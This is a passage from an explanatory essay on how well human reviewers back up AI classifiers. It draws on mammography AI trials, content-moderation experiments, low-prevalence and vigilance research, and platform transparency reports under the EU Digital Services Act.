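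Radiologists in those discussions seem to have trusted the AI too little. They recalled 4.6 percent of the women whom only the AI had flagged, and 22 percent of those recalled had cancer. They recalled 14.2 percent of the women whom only one radiologist had flagged, and 3.4 percent of those recalled had cancer. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives these figures and notes that follow-up will show whether the discussions wrongly dismissed more cancers among the women the AI flagged. A company that acts on a misuse classifier's flags only when its reviewers confirm them also runs the risk that reviewers will dismiss correct flags.

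Current AI also tends to miss the cancers that people miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested two versions of MASAI's AI on past examinations and found largely the same pattern as with the earlier software.

| Cancers given the top score of 10 | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that screening had detected | 87.1% | 93.5% |
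| Interval cancers | 45.0% | 44.5% |

The newer version improved only on cancers that human readers were already finding. If readers find about 740 of 1,000 cancers at screening and the other 260 appear later, as in MASAI's control group, the older version would give less than the top score to about 238 of the 1,000. Readers would find 95 of those, for a credit of 1.7. The newer version would give less than the top score to about 192, of which readers would find 48, for a credit of 1.3. These credits are rough because the calculation mixes data from two countries and some interval cancers may not have been visible at screening.

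### From mammograms to flagged conversations

In MASAI, a radiologist read every examination, including those with the lowest scores. The trial supports giving more human attention to high-scoring cases, but it provides no evidence for leaving the rest without human review, which is how conversations below a misuse classifier's threshold are usually handled.

An unmarked cancer is most like a harmful conversation that reaches a reviewer with a reassuring score, perhaps because a user reported it or because it fell in the uncertain band. A cancer marked in the wrong place is like a conversation in which the software highlights a rude joke but not the threat. In the earlier chatbot example, reviewers of the uncertain band had a credit of 2.1. If they did only as well as unaided readers did on unmarked cancers, the credit would be 1.4, and at the prompted readers' rate it would be 1.2. These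 figures are not estimates for misuse review, but they show how much a credit can shrink when selection, difficulty and influence all affect the same cases.

Influence could also work in the opposite direction, since a flag can make reviewers more suspicious. Most areas of a mammogram have no mark, whereas every case in an ordinary review queue is there because something flagged it. In the original mammography trial, a false prompt made readers 4.9 percentage points more likely to rate a harmless feature as suspicious. But the radiologists in the 2026 study rejected more false marks than they had without AI, so even within mammography the direction of the influence seems to depend on the tool and how it presents its findings.

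Reviewers may not notice when their classifier gets worse. In the 2004 experiment, the software missed two thirds of the cancers, up from about 30 percent in the sets the readers had seen before. Ten of the 20 readers filled in a questionnaire afterwards. Four of these ten thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its prompts more useful than in the original trial because fewer were distracting.

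## Experiments in content moderation and text labelling

Researchers have also tested how a machine's output affects people who judge text, a task closer to misuse review than reading X-rays. In most of these experiments, online workers judge short posts with or without seeing a machine's label, score or explanation.

### Explanations of what a post implies

Some posts are offensive without containing offensive words, such as one telling a woman to let the boys carry something heavy. In *BIASX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) tested a tool that adds a short note to each post, either naming the group it targets and the stereotype it implies or explaining why it is harmless. They asked 454 online workers to moderate 30 posts, choosing one of four actions for each, from allowing it to blocking it. Some workers saw no notes, some saw only the name of the targeted group, some saw notes by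 GPT-3.5 (an older language model), and some saw notes by the researchers.

Ten posts were easy, ten were toxic but looked harmless, and ten were harmless but looked toxic. The researchers picked the 20 hard posts from posts a toxicity classifier had got wrong, so the hard toxic posts are the kind a human backup would need to catch. Without notes, people chose the right action for 44 percent of them, compared with 85 percent of the easy posts. That gap is probably wider than usual, because the researchers kept only posts they agreed were hard.

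Overall, people chose the right action 61.8 percent of the time both with and without GPT-3.5's notes. With the notes, accuracy rose by 2.4 percentage points on the hard toxic posts and fell by 2.1 on the hard harmless ones. The researchers' own notes raised overall accuracy to 66.5 percent.

The next table reduces the four actions to a choice between toxic and not toxic.

| Posts | GPT-3.5's notes correct | People correct with GPT-3.5's notes | People correct with the researchers' notes |
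|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, toxic | 60% | 56.4% | 64.1% |
| Hard, harmless | 90% | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| Easy | 100% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| All | 83.3% | 77.4% | 80.4% |

People would have done better by adopting GPT-3.5's verdict, which was right for 83.3 percent of the posts. They also rejected good advice from the researchers, misjudging 36 percent of the hard toxic posts even though every note the researchers gave them was correct. Some of these errors were mild, because the table counts a decision to show a post with a warning as treating it as not toxic.

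A wrong note could make people less accurate, though. One post joked that in Alabama a dating site and a family-history site are the same website, implying that people there marry their relatives. GPT-3.5's note explained it as a joke about two unrelated websites. Only 39.8 percent of people who saw the note judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4 percent of those who saw no note. As a backup for a machine that missed this post, people would have had a credit of 2.2 without the note and 1.7 with it. On a post mocking a transgender person, GPT-3.5's note was correct, and accuracy rose from 39.7 to 60.2 percent. Both posts were selected for the paper as illustrations, so these effect sizes may not be typical.

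### Plausible mistakes

Software's mistakes seem to mislead people most when they are nearly right. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) gave 450 members of the public in Germany a feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal, and asked them to report the illegal ones under the right section of German law. For 150 participants, software highlighted one section and gave a brief reason. It was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. These participants chose the correct section 86.7 percent of the time when the software was right and 46.0 percent when it was wrong.

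Accuracy fell most when the wrong suggestion was a closely related offence, such as incitement to crime in place of incitement to hatred, and least when it was irrelevant. Another 150 people saw arguments for and against several sections. When the software was wrong, they were much more accurate (74.0 percent) than those given a suggestion. The study's accuracy tests compare only these two kinds of help, not the unaided group, so they don't show how many of the errors people would have made alone. The wrong suggestions always named another offence, so nobody saw an illegal post with a suggestion that it was harmless.

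Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, found a similar pattern in a task unrelated to moderation but with clear right answers. They showed 2,784 online workers tables from company reports, each with an emissions figure that supposedly came from an AI, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had actually written the figures and planted errors in some. Participants caught 82 percent of figures with mistyped digits and about 77 percent of those copied from the wrong part of the table. They caught only 31 percent of figures that broke the definitions in the instructions, even though these were on the screen.

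Lack of knowledge also led people to reject correct suggestions. 79 percent of participants marked one correct figure as wrong, and recognising that it was right required knowing two ways of counting emissions from electricity. The experiment had no unaided group, so it can't separate the influence of the suggestions from the difficulty of the tables. For misuse review, it still suggests that reviewers will notice an absurd label more easily than one that depends on a fine point of policy.

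Neither a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants nor the quality of the first three suggestions affected reliance. Participants did equally well on later tables whether those three suggestions were all right or all wrong. Requiring people to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion led them to reject fewer suggestions, both right and wrong, and accuracy hardly changed (68 percent with the requirement, 66 without). A review tool that requires a written reason only when a reviewer overrules the classifier could discourage overruling in the same way.

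Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. Among those who had completed an earlier survey, the sceptics rejected more correct suggestions but missed fewer errors, and were more accurate overall. The researchers did not assign these attitudes, so making reviewers more sceptical might not have the same result.

### Studies that found no loss of accuracy

Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, asked 480 online workers to judge 48 Wikipedia comments each. The workers predicted what share of other people would find each comment toxic, choosing from four ranges. The researchers deliberately picked many comments that their model got wrong, so the model's accuracy on the sample was only 37.5 percent. Workers were right 54.4 percent of the time on their own and 52.5 percent when they saw the model's prediction,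 a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Even so, the predictions influenced them, raising their agreement with the model from 43 to 53.5 percent. Accuracy can stay level even as agreement rises, because gains on comments the model gets right can offset losses on the others, and because a person choosing among four answers can switch from one wrong answer to another. Stable average accuracy therefore doesn't show that people judge independently, and it is weak evidence of how well they judge the comments the model gets wrong.

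Another group saw no prediction, only highlights on the words the model classified as toxic. These workers chose too low a toxicity range for a comment in 35 percent of their judgments, compared with 28 percent for workers who saw neither highlights nor predictions. They chose too high a range in 13 percent, compared with 18 percent. The model tends to highlight nothing in a comment it rates as harmless, so a comment without highlights may reassure people in the same way as an unmarked mammogram.

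The most encouraging result comes from working moderators. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) had 25 Snapchat moderators judge 2,400 posts each. The moderators saw a third of the posts on their own, a third with the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and a third with labels on the phrases that supposedly broke it. In each third, 80 percent of the posts were hateful with correct explanations, 10 percent were hateful with wrong explanations, and 10 percent were harmless but classed as violations by the simulated software.

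Neither kind of explanation significantly changed the moderators' accuracy, even on posts where the software was wrong. The labelled phrases saved them 1.34 seconds per post, out of about 18. Moderators may have resisted the wrong policy rules partly by not reading them, since 92 percent said they ignored the rules or looked at them only when in doubt. This reason fits the labelled phrases less well, since 60 percent said they used the phrases consistently.

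These moderators resisted false alarms well, but the experiment didn't test how they would respond to misses, because none of them saw a hateful post that the software had passed as harmless. The software's output treated every hateful post as hateful, even when the stated reason was wrong. Experienced mammogram readers seemed less misled by false marks than by missing ones.

### When suggestions change the answer key

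Showing people a classifier's suggestions can distort measurements of the classifier's performance as well as the decisions people make with it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 online workers label excerpts from community conversations by theme, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. For a set of 200 excerpts, the majority of workers without suggestions endorsed 40 percent of the labels chosen by the language model GPT-4. When other workers saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, the majority endorsed 81 to 87 percent, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions.

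The suggestions also changed what the conversations appeared to be about. Workers who saw suggestions found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 19 excerpts, compared with four for workers who didn't. The workers with suggestions don't seem to have stopped paying attention, because they failed simple comprehension checks no more often than the others. They were no faster, and they reported more confidence in their answers.

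These themes are open to interpretation, so the experiment can't show how often people were right when GPT-4 was wrong. Some of the shift may be an improvement, if GPT-4 noticed themes that people had overlooked. The shift becomes a problem when researchers use the new labels to grade the model. Schroeder and colleagues calculated GPT-4's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true labels a model finds with the share of its own labels that are true. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 against the unaided workers' labels and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions.

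A misuse classifier could get the same undeserved improvement. Suppose a sample contains 100 harmful conversations and the classifier flags 70. Perfect auditors who can't see its scores find the other 30 and correctly report a sensitivity of 70 percent. If auditors instead see a reassuring score on those 30 and judge only 10 of them harmful, they record 80 harmful conversations and report a sensitivity of 87.5 percent.

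The same records would also overstate the auditors' performance. The auditors caught 10 of the classifier's 30 misses, for a credit of 1.5, but the other 20 no longer appear as harmful, so the auditors seem to have caught every miss. Agreement between auditors wouldn't expose the problem. *Prompting in the Dark* (2025) reports that people who saw a language model's explanations agreed more with its labels and with each other. In Schroeder's experiment, the share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers endorsed rose from 8 to 38 percent when the screen highlighted those labels in advance.

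### Advice from a machine with different blind spots

A human backup is most useful when the machine fails on cases that people find easy. In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) tested whether people respond differently to advice from a machine that fails in this way. In the first stage, 305 people answered three kinds of question without help: whether a person in a photo was over 21, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet their partner again.

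The researchers used these answers to build artificial advisers that were equally accurate but made different mistakes. One erred only on the questions people found hardest, one only on those people found easiest, and one at random. Another 596 people then answered each question, saw an adviser's answer and could change their own.

When the advice contradicted their first answer, people adopted it 43 percent of the time if the adviser made the kinds of mistakes people make, and 26 percent of the time if it made mistakes where people are usually right. They also rated the humanlike adviser as more accurate, although it wasn't. The estimates below are derived from the paper's regression and listed separately for good and bad advice.

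| Where the adviser errs | People adopt correct opposing advice | People adopt wrong opposing advice |
|---|---|---|
| On questions people find hard | 47% | 34% |
| At random | 37% | 21% |
| On questions people find easy | 36% | 12% |

The pattern may arise because people trust an adviser less after seeing it make mistakes that look absurd. The difficulty of the questions could also produce much of it, since people are surer of their own answers to easy questions and so more likely to reject wrong advice on them. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

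Either way, the result favours diversity when a person backs up a classifier. Suppose reviewers alone would catch 80 percent of the misses of a classifier that errs on easy cases, but 40 percent of the misses of one that errs on hard cases. If wrong advice changed their minds at the rates in the table, they would catch about 70 percent of the first classifier's misses and 26 percent of the second's. The credits would fall from 5 to 3.4 for the first and from 1.7 to 1.4 for the second. Reviewers might lose more in practice, because people in the experiment committed to an answer before they saw any advice, while a review screen may show the classifier's score first.

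Diversity has a drawback when the company acts only on flags that a reviewer confirms. A classifier that spots harm people tend to overlook will often contradict the reviewer, who could reject many of its most valuable flags. In the experiment, when the adviser that was strong where people were weak correctly disagreed with them, they rejected its advice 64 percent of the time. That adviser still changed more answers overall than the humanlike one, because it disagreed with people more often, and it improved their accuracy slightly more.

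### People with AI compared with AI alone

People tend to waste good advice in many kinds of work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them produced a gain when people were better alone and a loss when the AI was. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) puts the gain at 0.46 and the loss at 0.54, and adds that people with AI still outperformed people alone by 0.64.

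Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but the pattern has held with newer systems. The same team's update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the first analysis. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations. Results varied widely between experiments. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the team made only small checks.

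These averages mix accuracy with speed and other measures, so they can't be converted into a credit. They matter most where a reviewer has the final say over a classifier that is better at the task, because the reviewer may overrule more correct verdicts than wrong ones. A reviewer who can only flag additional content can't increase the number of misses. The 2026 update also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this comparison was exploratory and doesn't establish cause.

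### Who took part and what they judged

The 25 Snapchat moderators are the only professional reviewers in the moderation and labelling experiments described here, and nearly half of them said the posts differed from those they usually handle. Results from online workers may not apply well to professionals, since online workers benefited less from AI than other participants did in the 2026 meta-analysis.

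None of these experiments used chatbot conversations in which someone was planning harm. Participants judged a comment, a short excerpt or a table, often in under a minute, while a reviewer of the conversation about the former supervisor might need to read two weeks of messages. The experiments also didn't test trained reviewers on harmful cases that a real classifier had scored as safe, showing the score to some reviewers and hiding it from others. That comparison would show how much of the reviewers' ability to catch the classifier's misses remains when they can see its score.

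Most of the tasks were also short. Participants judged 30 posts in the BiasX study and ten tables in *Bias in the Loop*. The Snapchat study came closer to a real workload, but about 90 percent of its posts were hateful. In the earlier chatbot example, about 8 percent of flagged conversations and about one in 100,000 unflagged ones were harmful. A moderator who expects nearly every post to break the rules has little reason to dismiss one, but a reviewer who has just cleared 50 harmless conversations may be quicker to clear the next.

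## Experiments on rare targets and changing caseloads

Even when a company hides the classifier's scores from its reviewers, they learn from the cases they read how often its flags are correct, and this can change how they judge later cases. The classifier can therefore affect reviewers through the mix of cases it sends them.

### How expectations move a reviewer's threshold

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well people can tell two kinds of case apart and how much evidence they require before they choose "harmful". Psychologists call this threshold the criterion.

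Suppose a reviewer's suspicion of each conversation can be measured on a scale. Suspicion averages 0 for harmless conversations and 2 for harmful ones, and in both groups it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap, so any threshold for flagging conversations produces some errors. If p is the prevalence of harmful conversations, the threshold that produces the fewest errors is 1 + ½ ln((1 − p) / p).

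| Share of cases that are harmful | Best threshold | Harmful cases missed | Harmless cases judged harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 | 54% | 2% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 90% | −0.1 | 2% | 54% |

In a queue of 1,000 cases with 100 harmful ones, a threshold of 1.0 would lead to about 16 misses and 143 false alarms. Raising it to 2.1 would lead to about 54 misses and 16 false alarms, so total errors would fall from 159 to 70. A reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should therefore use the higher threshold. But if the company considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold for this queue is still 1.0.

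The trade greatly weakens a safety argument. If this reviewer backed up a classifier whose errors were unrelated to the reviewer's own, moving from 1.0 to 2.1 would lower the credit from 6.3 to 1.9, even though the reviewer could still tell harmful conversations from harmless ones as well as before.

### Rare targets in the laboratory and at work

People raise their thresholds when targets are rare. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures made to resemble X-rayed luggage. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did, and 30 percent when one in 100 did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

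*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, people's threshold for reporting a target was 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare than when they appeared about half the time. Their ability to tell targets from other items hardly changed. The true shift in threshold may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

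Professional experience made no reliable difference in that analysis. In one of the experiments on professionals, newly trained airport screeners viewed five sets of images, with many banned objects in the fourth set and few in the others. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the screeners spotted a larger share of the threats in the fourth set, and that the improvement carried over into the fifth.

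In *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found a similar effect in breast screening. Readers missed 30 percent of a set of cancers in the clinic but only 12 percent of the same cancers in a test where cancer was common. Other differences between the clinic and the test may have contributed to the gap. The test's miss rate gives a credit of 8.3, while the clinic's gives 3.3, before allowing for any link between human and machine errors.

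The effect doesn't always appear. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. This gives little reassurance about misuse review, where the cases that most need a backup are hard.

A target can also be rare within a queue that contains many other harms. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. If one case in ten in a review queue breaks the rules, almost all of those violations may be harassment and spam, with one attack plan in several thousand cases. A reviewer's overall catch rate would then be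 a very poor guide to how reliably they catch attack plans.

### When threats become rarer, milder things look threatening

Other experiments found the opposite shift. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50 to 6 percent. Those students began to call some dots blue that they had earlier said were not blue. This happened even when the researchers warned students about the decrease, told them to be consistent or offered them money to be consistent.

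The effect also appeared in judgments closer to a moderator's. As threatening faces became rarer, students began to see neutral faces as threatening. In another experiment, 84 students acted as an ethics board and read 240 short research proposals. When the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4 percent, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones, such as giving people a plant that causes itching and telling them it cures itching.

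A review queue could change in the same way after a classifier starts to block the worst material automatically. If reviewers respond like these students, they will begin to treat rude jokes as violations, but they will also catch more veiled threats. Concept widening could therefore raise the credit and also cause more wrongful bans.

### Which result fits a review queue

Feedback explains much of the contradiction. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot experiment with online participants. Each participant judged one series with feedback on whether each answer was right and another series without feedback. When blue dots became rare, the same people called fewer dots blue with feedback and more dots blue without it.

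Lyu and colleagues suggest that people track different things with and without feedback. Without feedback, people notice they are answering "blue" less often, suspect they have become too strict, and relax. With feedback, they learn that most of their errors are false alarms, simply because most dots aren't blue, and become stricter.

The kind of task also matters. The students in Levari's experiments could see each dot or proposal and only had to classify it, whereas luggage screeners must first find the object. Caruso and colleagues describe searches for road hazards and for cancerous blood cells in which withholding feedback removed the low-prevalence effect but didn't reliably produce the opposite shift.

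Misuse reviewers have to both search and judge. In the conversation about the former supervisor, the reviewer must find the relevant lines in two weeks of messages and then decide whether they amount to planning violence. Reviewers also get lopsided feedback, since appeals reveal only false alarms. Lyu's explanation implies that a reviewer who hears only about wrongful bans would come to count fewer things as harmful. Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment that supports the reverse effect, in which exaggerated reports of missed cancers made people too ready to see cancer.

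The low-prevalence effect is therefore the safer assumption for long conversations, particularly if the company tells reviewers about overturned bans. Concept widening seems more likely when reviewers judge short, ambiguous posts and never learn whether they were right. One reviewer could show both effects, missing a threat in a long transcript and then banning someone for a dark joke. None of these experiments used a misuse queue, so a company would have to measure which way its own reviewers shift.

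### Alarms that are mostly false

Security analysts review a similar queue of alarms from software that watches computer networks for attacks. Often more than 95 percent of those alarms are false, according to *Cry Wolf* (2020), which describes a platform for experiments on such analysts. The paper cites earlier research in which rare real events and frequent false alarms made human operators perform worse.

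Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found in 1995 that most people respond to alarms about as often as they expect the alarms to be true. If a quarter of alarms are real, someone who responds this way and can't tell real alarms from false ones will ignore three quarters of the real ones. Misuse reviewers can't ignore a flag because they have to close every case, but they can read less of the conversation before dismissing the flag.

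A later experiment with security alarms gave a more reassuring result. Layman and Roden (2023) compared two groups of people, one with a false alarm rate of 50 percent and the other with a rate of 86 percent. The second group took longer, and a smaller share of the alarms they confirmed were real, but the two groups did not differ significantly in the share of real attacks they caught. Part of the drop in correct confirmations would be expected even if both groups judged alarms equally well, because more of the second group's alarms were false. Real attacks also made up 14 percent of the second group's alarms, which is high compared with the 1 to 5 percent prevalence in most experiments on rare targets.

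### Long sessions

Classic laboratory studies found that people watching for rare signals detect fewer of them as time passes, a change known as the vigilance decrement. European rules let airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, probably because of those studies, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023). However, the studies are only loosely comparable to screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that they used brief signals, while an X-ray image stays on the screen until the screener moves on. Flagged conversations also stay on the screen, so the same caution applies to reviewing them.

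Buser tested professional screeners for an hour. One group took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes and the other worked without stopping. Both groups kept their ability to tell dangerous bags from harmless ones, and the breaks did not affect it, but the screeners' thresholds for calling a bag dangerous shifted during the hour.

In a four-month study at a European airport, screeners worked in sessions of up to 60 minutes. Their threat detection declined during a session only when they had many images to check per minute. They also worked faster and rejected fewer bags later in the session, which would look like greater efficiency in a company's statistics. Screeners differed widely in how long they worked, so people who tire quickly may have contributed little to the figures for the last half hour.

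For misuse review, these results suggest that the pace of work matters more than session length, at least within the first hour. They don't cover a whole shift, and reading a disturbing conversation may tire people differently from looking at luggage.

### A broad queue and a narrow one

Suppose one company sets its classifier to flag anything slightly suspicious, so that 10 percent of the cases in its review queue are harmful. Another company flags only cases that look blatant, and 90 percent of its queue is harmful. Both companies hire equally able reviewers and hide the classifier's scores from them.

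In the broad queue, reviewers who learn from their errors will tend to demand strong evidence and miss more harm. With the thresholds in the table, they would miss 54 percent of the harmful cases. In the narrow queue, they would miss only 2 percent but would confirm 54 percent of the false alarms, so they would do little to protect users from wrongful bans. Those thresholds minimise errors, and real reviewers may not adjust theirs as far.

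Without feedback, reviewers could make the opposite errors. Reviewers of the broad queue might widen their idea of harm and ban more harmless users. Reviewers of the narrow queue might see a veiled threat as mild after a long run of blatant ones. Levari and colleagues found this second effect too. When blue dots became more common, students stopped calling some of the ambiguous ones blue.

Each company could report good results for its reviewers, but those results would not predict how its reviewers would do in the other queue. Reviewers who change queues may also bring their old expectations, as the airport screeners did after their fourth set. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* suggests that a mismatch between expected and true prevalence can itself cause errors, and that expectations based on experience affect a search differently from those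 based on instructions. Telling reviewers that the new queue is different may therefore not be enough.

Harm is even rarer in unflagged traffic. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, the best threshold in the example is about 6.8, far above where almost all harmful conversations fall, so the reviewer would make the fewest errors by calling everything harmless. The earlier calculations for random audits assumed that auditors catch 80 percent of the harmful conversations they read. A company can't take that figure from its review queue. It would have to test auditors on material in which harm is almost as rare as in the random sample.

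The same problem affects plans to send reviewers more cases. In the earlier example, widening the uncertain band to include nine tenths of the classifier's misses raised the credit from 2.1 to 3.6, assuming reviewers still caught 80 percent of the harm they saw. If the extra harmless conversations in the wider band lowered the reviewers' catch rate to 60 percent, the credit would be only 2.2.

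## What records of platform moderation and scored casework show

Social media platforms have combined classifiers and human reviewers for years. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires the largest ones to report twice a year on what they took down, who moderates their content, and the accuracy and error rate of their automated systems, according to the European Commission. Since July 2025 they have had to use a standard format. The reports cover far more decisions than any experiment, but lawmakers wanted them for public accountability, and they are poorly suited to measuring how well human reviewers back up classifiers.

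### What the published figures count

TikTok's EU figures show the problem. The figures in the table come from summaries of the company's reports in Social Media Today, Mobile Marketing Reads (*TikTok EU users reach 178 million*) and The Star (*TikTok reaches 159 million monthly active users in Europe*, 2025).

| Figure | Value | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Automated share | 94.1% of about 104 million removals (first half of 2026) | Removals that no person reviewed first |
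| Accuracy of automation | 97.6% (second half of 2025) | Automated decisions that held up later |
| Human moderators | 3,738 (first half of 2026) | Staff who cover the EU |
| Reversals | Almost 1.5 million items (second half of 2024) | Content that TikTok put back after a user contested its decision |

People took part in the roughly 6 million removals that were not automated, which is about 1,600 per moderator over six months, or 13 per working day. The moderators presumably judged much more content, because they also review posts and decide to leave them up. The figure excludes those decisions, including any that left a harmful video up by mistake.

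The accuracy figure concerns false alarms. If it applied to all of the roughly 105 million automated removals in the second half of 2025, TikTok's software wrongly removed about 2.5 million items. That estimate depends on how the company finds its errors. In its first report under the Act, the *DSA Transparency Report* (2023), TikTok judged its automation by the outcomes of user appeals, which misses wrong removals that nobody contests.

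The figures are also hard to reconcile. Social Media Today reports that TikTok gave an accuracy of 99.1 percent for the second half of 2024. If the 1.5 million items TikTok restored in that period were the other 0.9 percent, its software would have made about 167 million removals in six months. A year later, TikTok reported only 112 million, even though it was counting comments for the first time. The accuracy rate and the count of restored items must therefore cover different things. Perhaps moderators, not software, had removed many of the restored items.

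An average can hide large differences between languages. According to leaked Meta documents described by the digital rights group EFF, the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77 percent of the time. Meta's systems also failed to detect hate speech in many instances.

Other platforms rely on automation too. *Trading nuance for scale* analyzed 439 million statements of reasons from eight very large platforms and found that software enforced the vast majority of the decisions. A statement of reasons is the notice that a platform must send a user when it restricts their content or account. Platforms send no such notice when they leave a harmful post alone, so the data don't show which harmful posts they missed.

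Calculating a reviewer's credit requires the classifier's and the reviewer's verdicts on the same harmful posts, but the Act's reports give only totals. Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026), the Danish version of Snapchat's report, puts appeals, automated systems and human staff in three separate tables, so a reader can't connect a classifier's error to a reviewer's verdict. Meta (2025) says it could not always separate Facebook's data from that of its other services. The European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* describes a December 2, 2026 meeting where platforms and regulators discussed data quality and inconsistent reporting. Better data would help, but totals for content that a platform has acted on would still be subject to verification bias.

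### Complaints about posts that stayed up

Complaints under the Act can expose posts that platforms wrongly left up, because users may challenge a decision to keep a post as well as a decision to remove one. If the platform rejects the complaint, they can take the dispute to an independent body. *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* (Glismann, 2026) reports that one such body, the Appeals Centre Europe, has found more than 1,700 cases in which platforms decided wrongly, removing either too much or too little.

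Suppose a user reports a threat, the platform leaves it up, and the independent body decides that it broke the rules. The classifier and a second check have then both missed the post. If a person made the second check, this double failure lowers the reviewer's credit. A company could calculate a credit for reported posts by comparing the number of such failures with the number of reported posts that its reviewers correctly took down. The count of lost disputes gives only the number of failures, and it doesn't separate human decisions from automated ones.

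According to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, dispute bodies overturned platforms' decisions in 52 percent of the cases they resolved. That doesn't mean platforms get half of all their decisions wrong, because users with weak cases are less likely to pursue a dispute this far. Platforms can also make complaining difficult. The law firm Slaughter and May reports a preliminary finding by the Commission that Meta had not given users adequate ways to report illegal content or challenge decisions. When a user gives up on a report, the platform may have missed a violation that nobody will count.

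### What the law asks of the human

Article 20 of the Act gives users at least six months to complain about a removal, free of charge, and requires platforms to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not by automated means alone. The Act doesn't require a person to look at a post before a platform removes it.

Lawyers disagree about how many complaints staff must read under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Griffin and Stallman argue in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024) that staff must supervise the system but need not examine every complaint. They cite Recital 58, an explanatory passage in the Act, which they read as calling for human review of complaint-handling systems, not individual complaints. They also doubt that reading more complaints would help, because they expect overworked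 moderators to defer to the software. YouTube removed 1.16 billion comments in one three-month period, so if users contested only 1 percent of them, reviewers would have 11.6 million to judge. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, by contrast, wants human moderators to decide appeals.

Under the first reading, a platform could comply with the Act even if no person read a particular complaint. In a safety argument, legal compliance therefore can't count as evidence that a reviewer examined a case, let alone judged it independently.

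Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A provider must supply such a system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much (which the Act calls "automation bias"), and disregard or reverse its output. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This protects people from false matches but doesn't help find matches the system missed.

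Content moderation isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 doesn't govern platforms' classifiers. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for these duties, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for most of the listed uses. Even where Article 14 applies, making overseers aware that they may rely too much on a system is a modest requirement. The mammography experiments suggest that a warning does little for someone who considers the absence of a flag reasonable evidence that nothing is wrong. Article 14 sets no limit on how often overseers may follow a wrong output.

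### Fewer people behind the software

TikTok's reports show a sharp fall in the number of human moderators. The company had 6,354 moderators for the EU in its October 2024 report and 5,807 by that December, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*. By the second half of 2025 it had about 3,670, and it added 64 in the first half of 2026. Its EU audience grew from about 150 million to 189 million over the same period, so the number of moderators per million users fell from about 42 to 20.

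The reason isn't clear from the numbers. Social Media Today says TikTok may have been correcting its staffing, but considers increased reliance on AI more likely.

The effect on safety depends on what the departed moderators did. If they confirmed the software's flags before TikTok acted, losing them could mean fewer missed violations but more wrongful removals. If they read user reports or doubtful videos, their replacement has to catch what the first classifier missed, and a second model trained on the same labels may miss the same violations.

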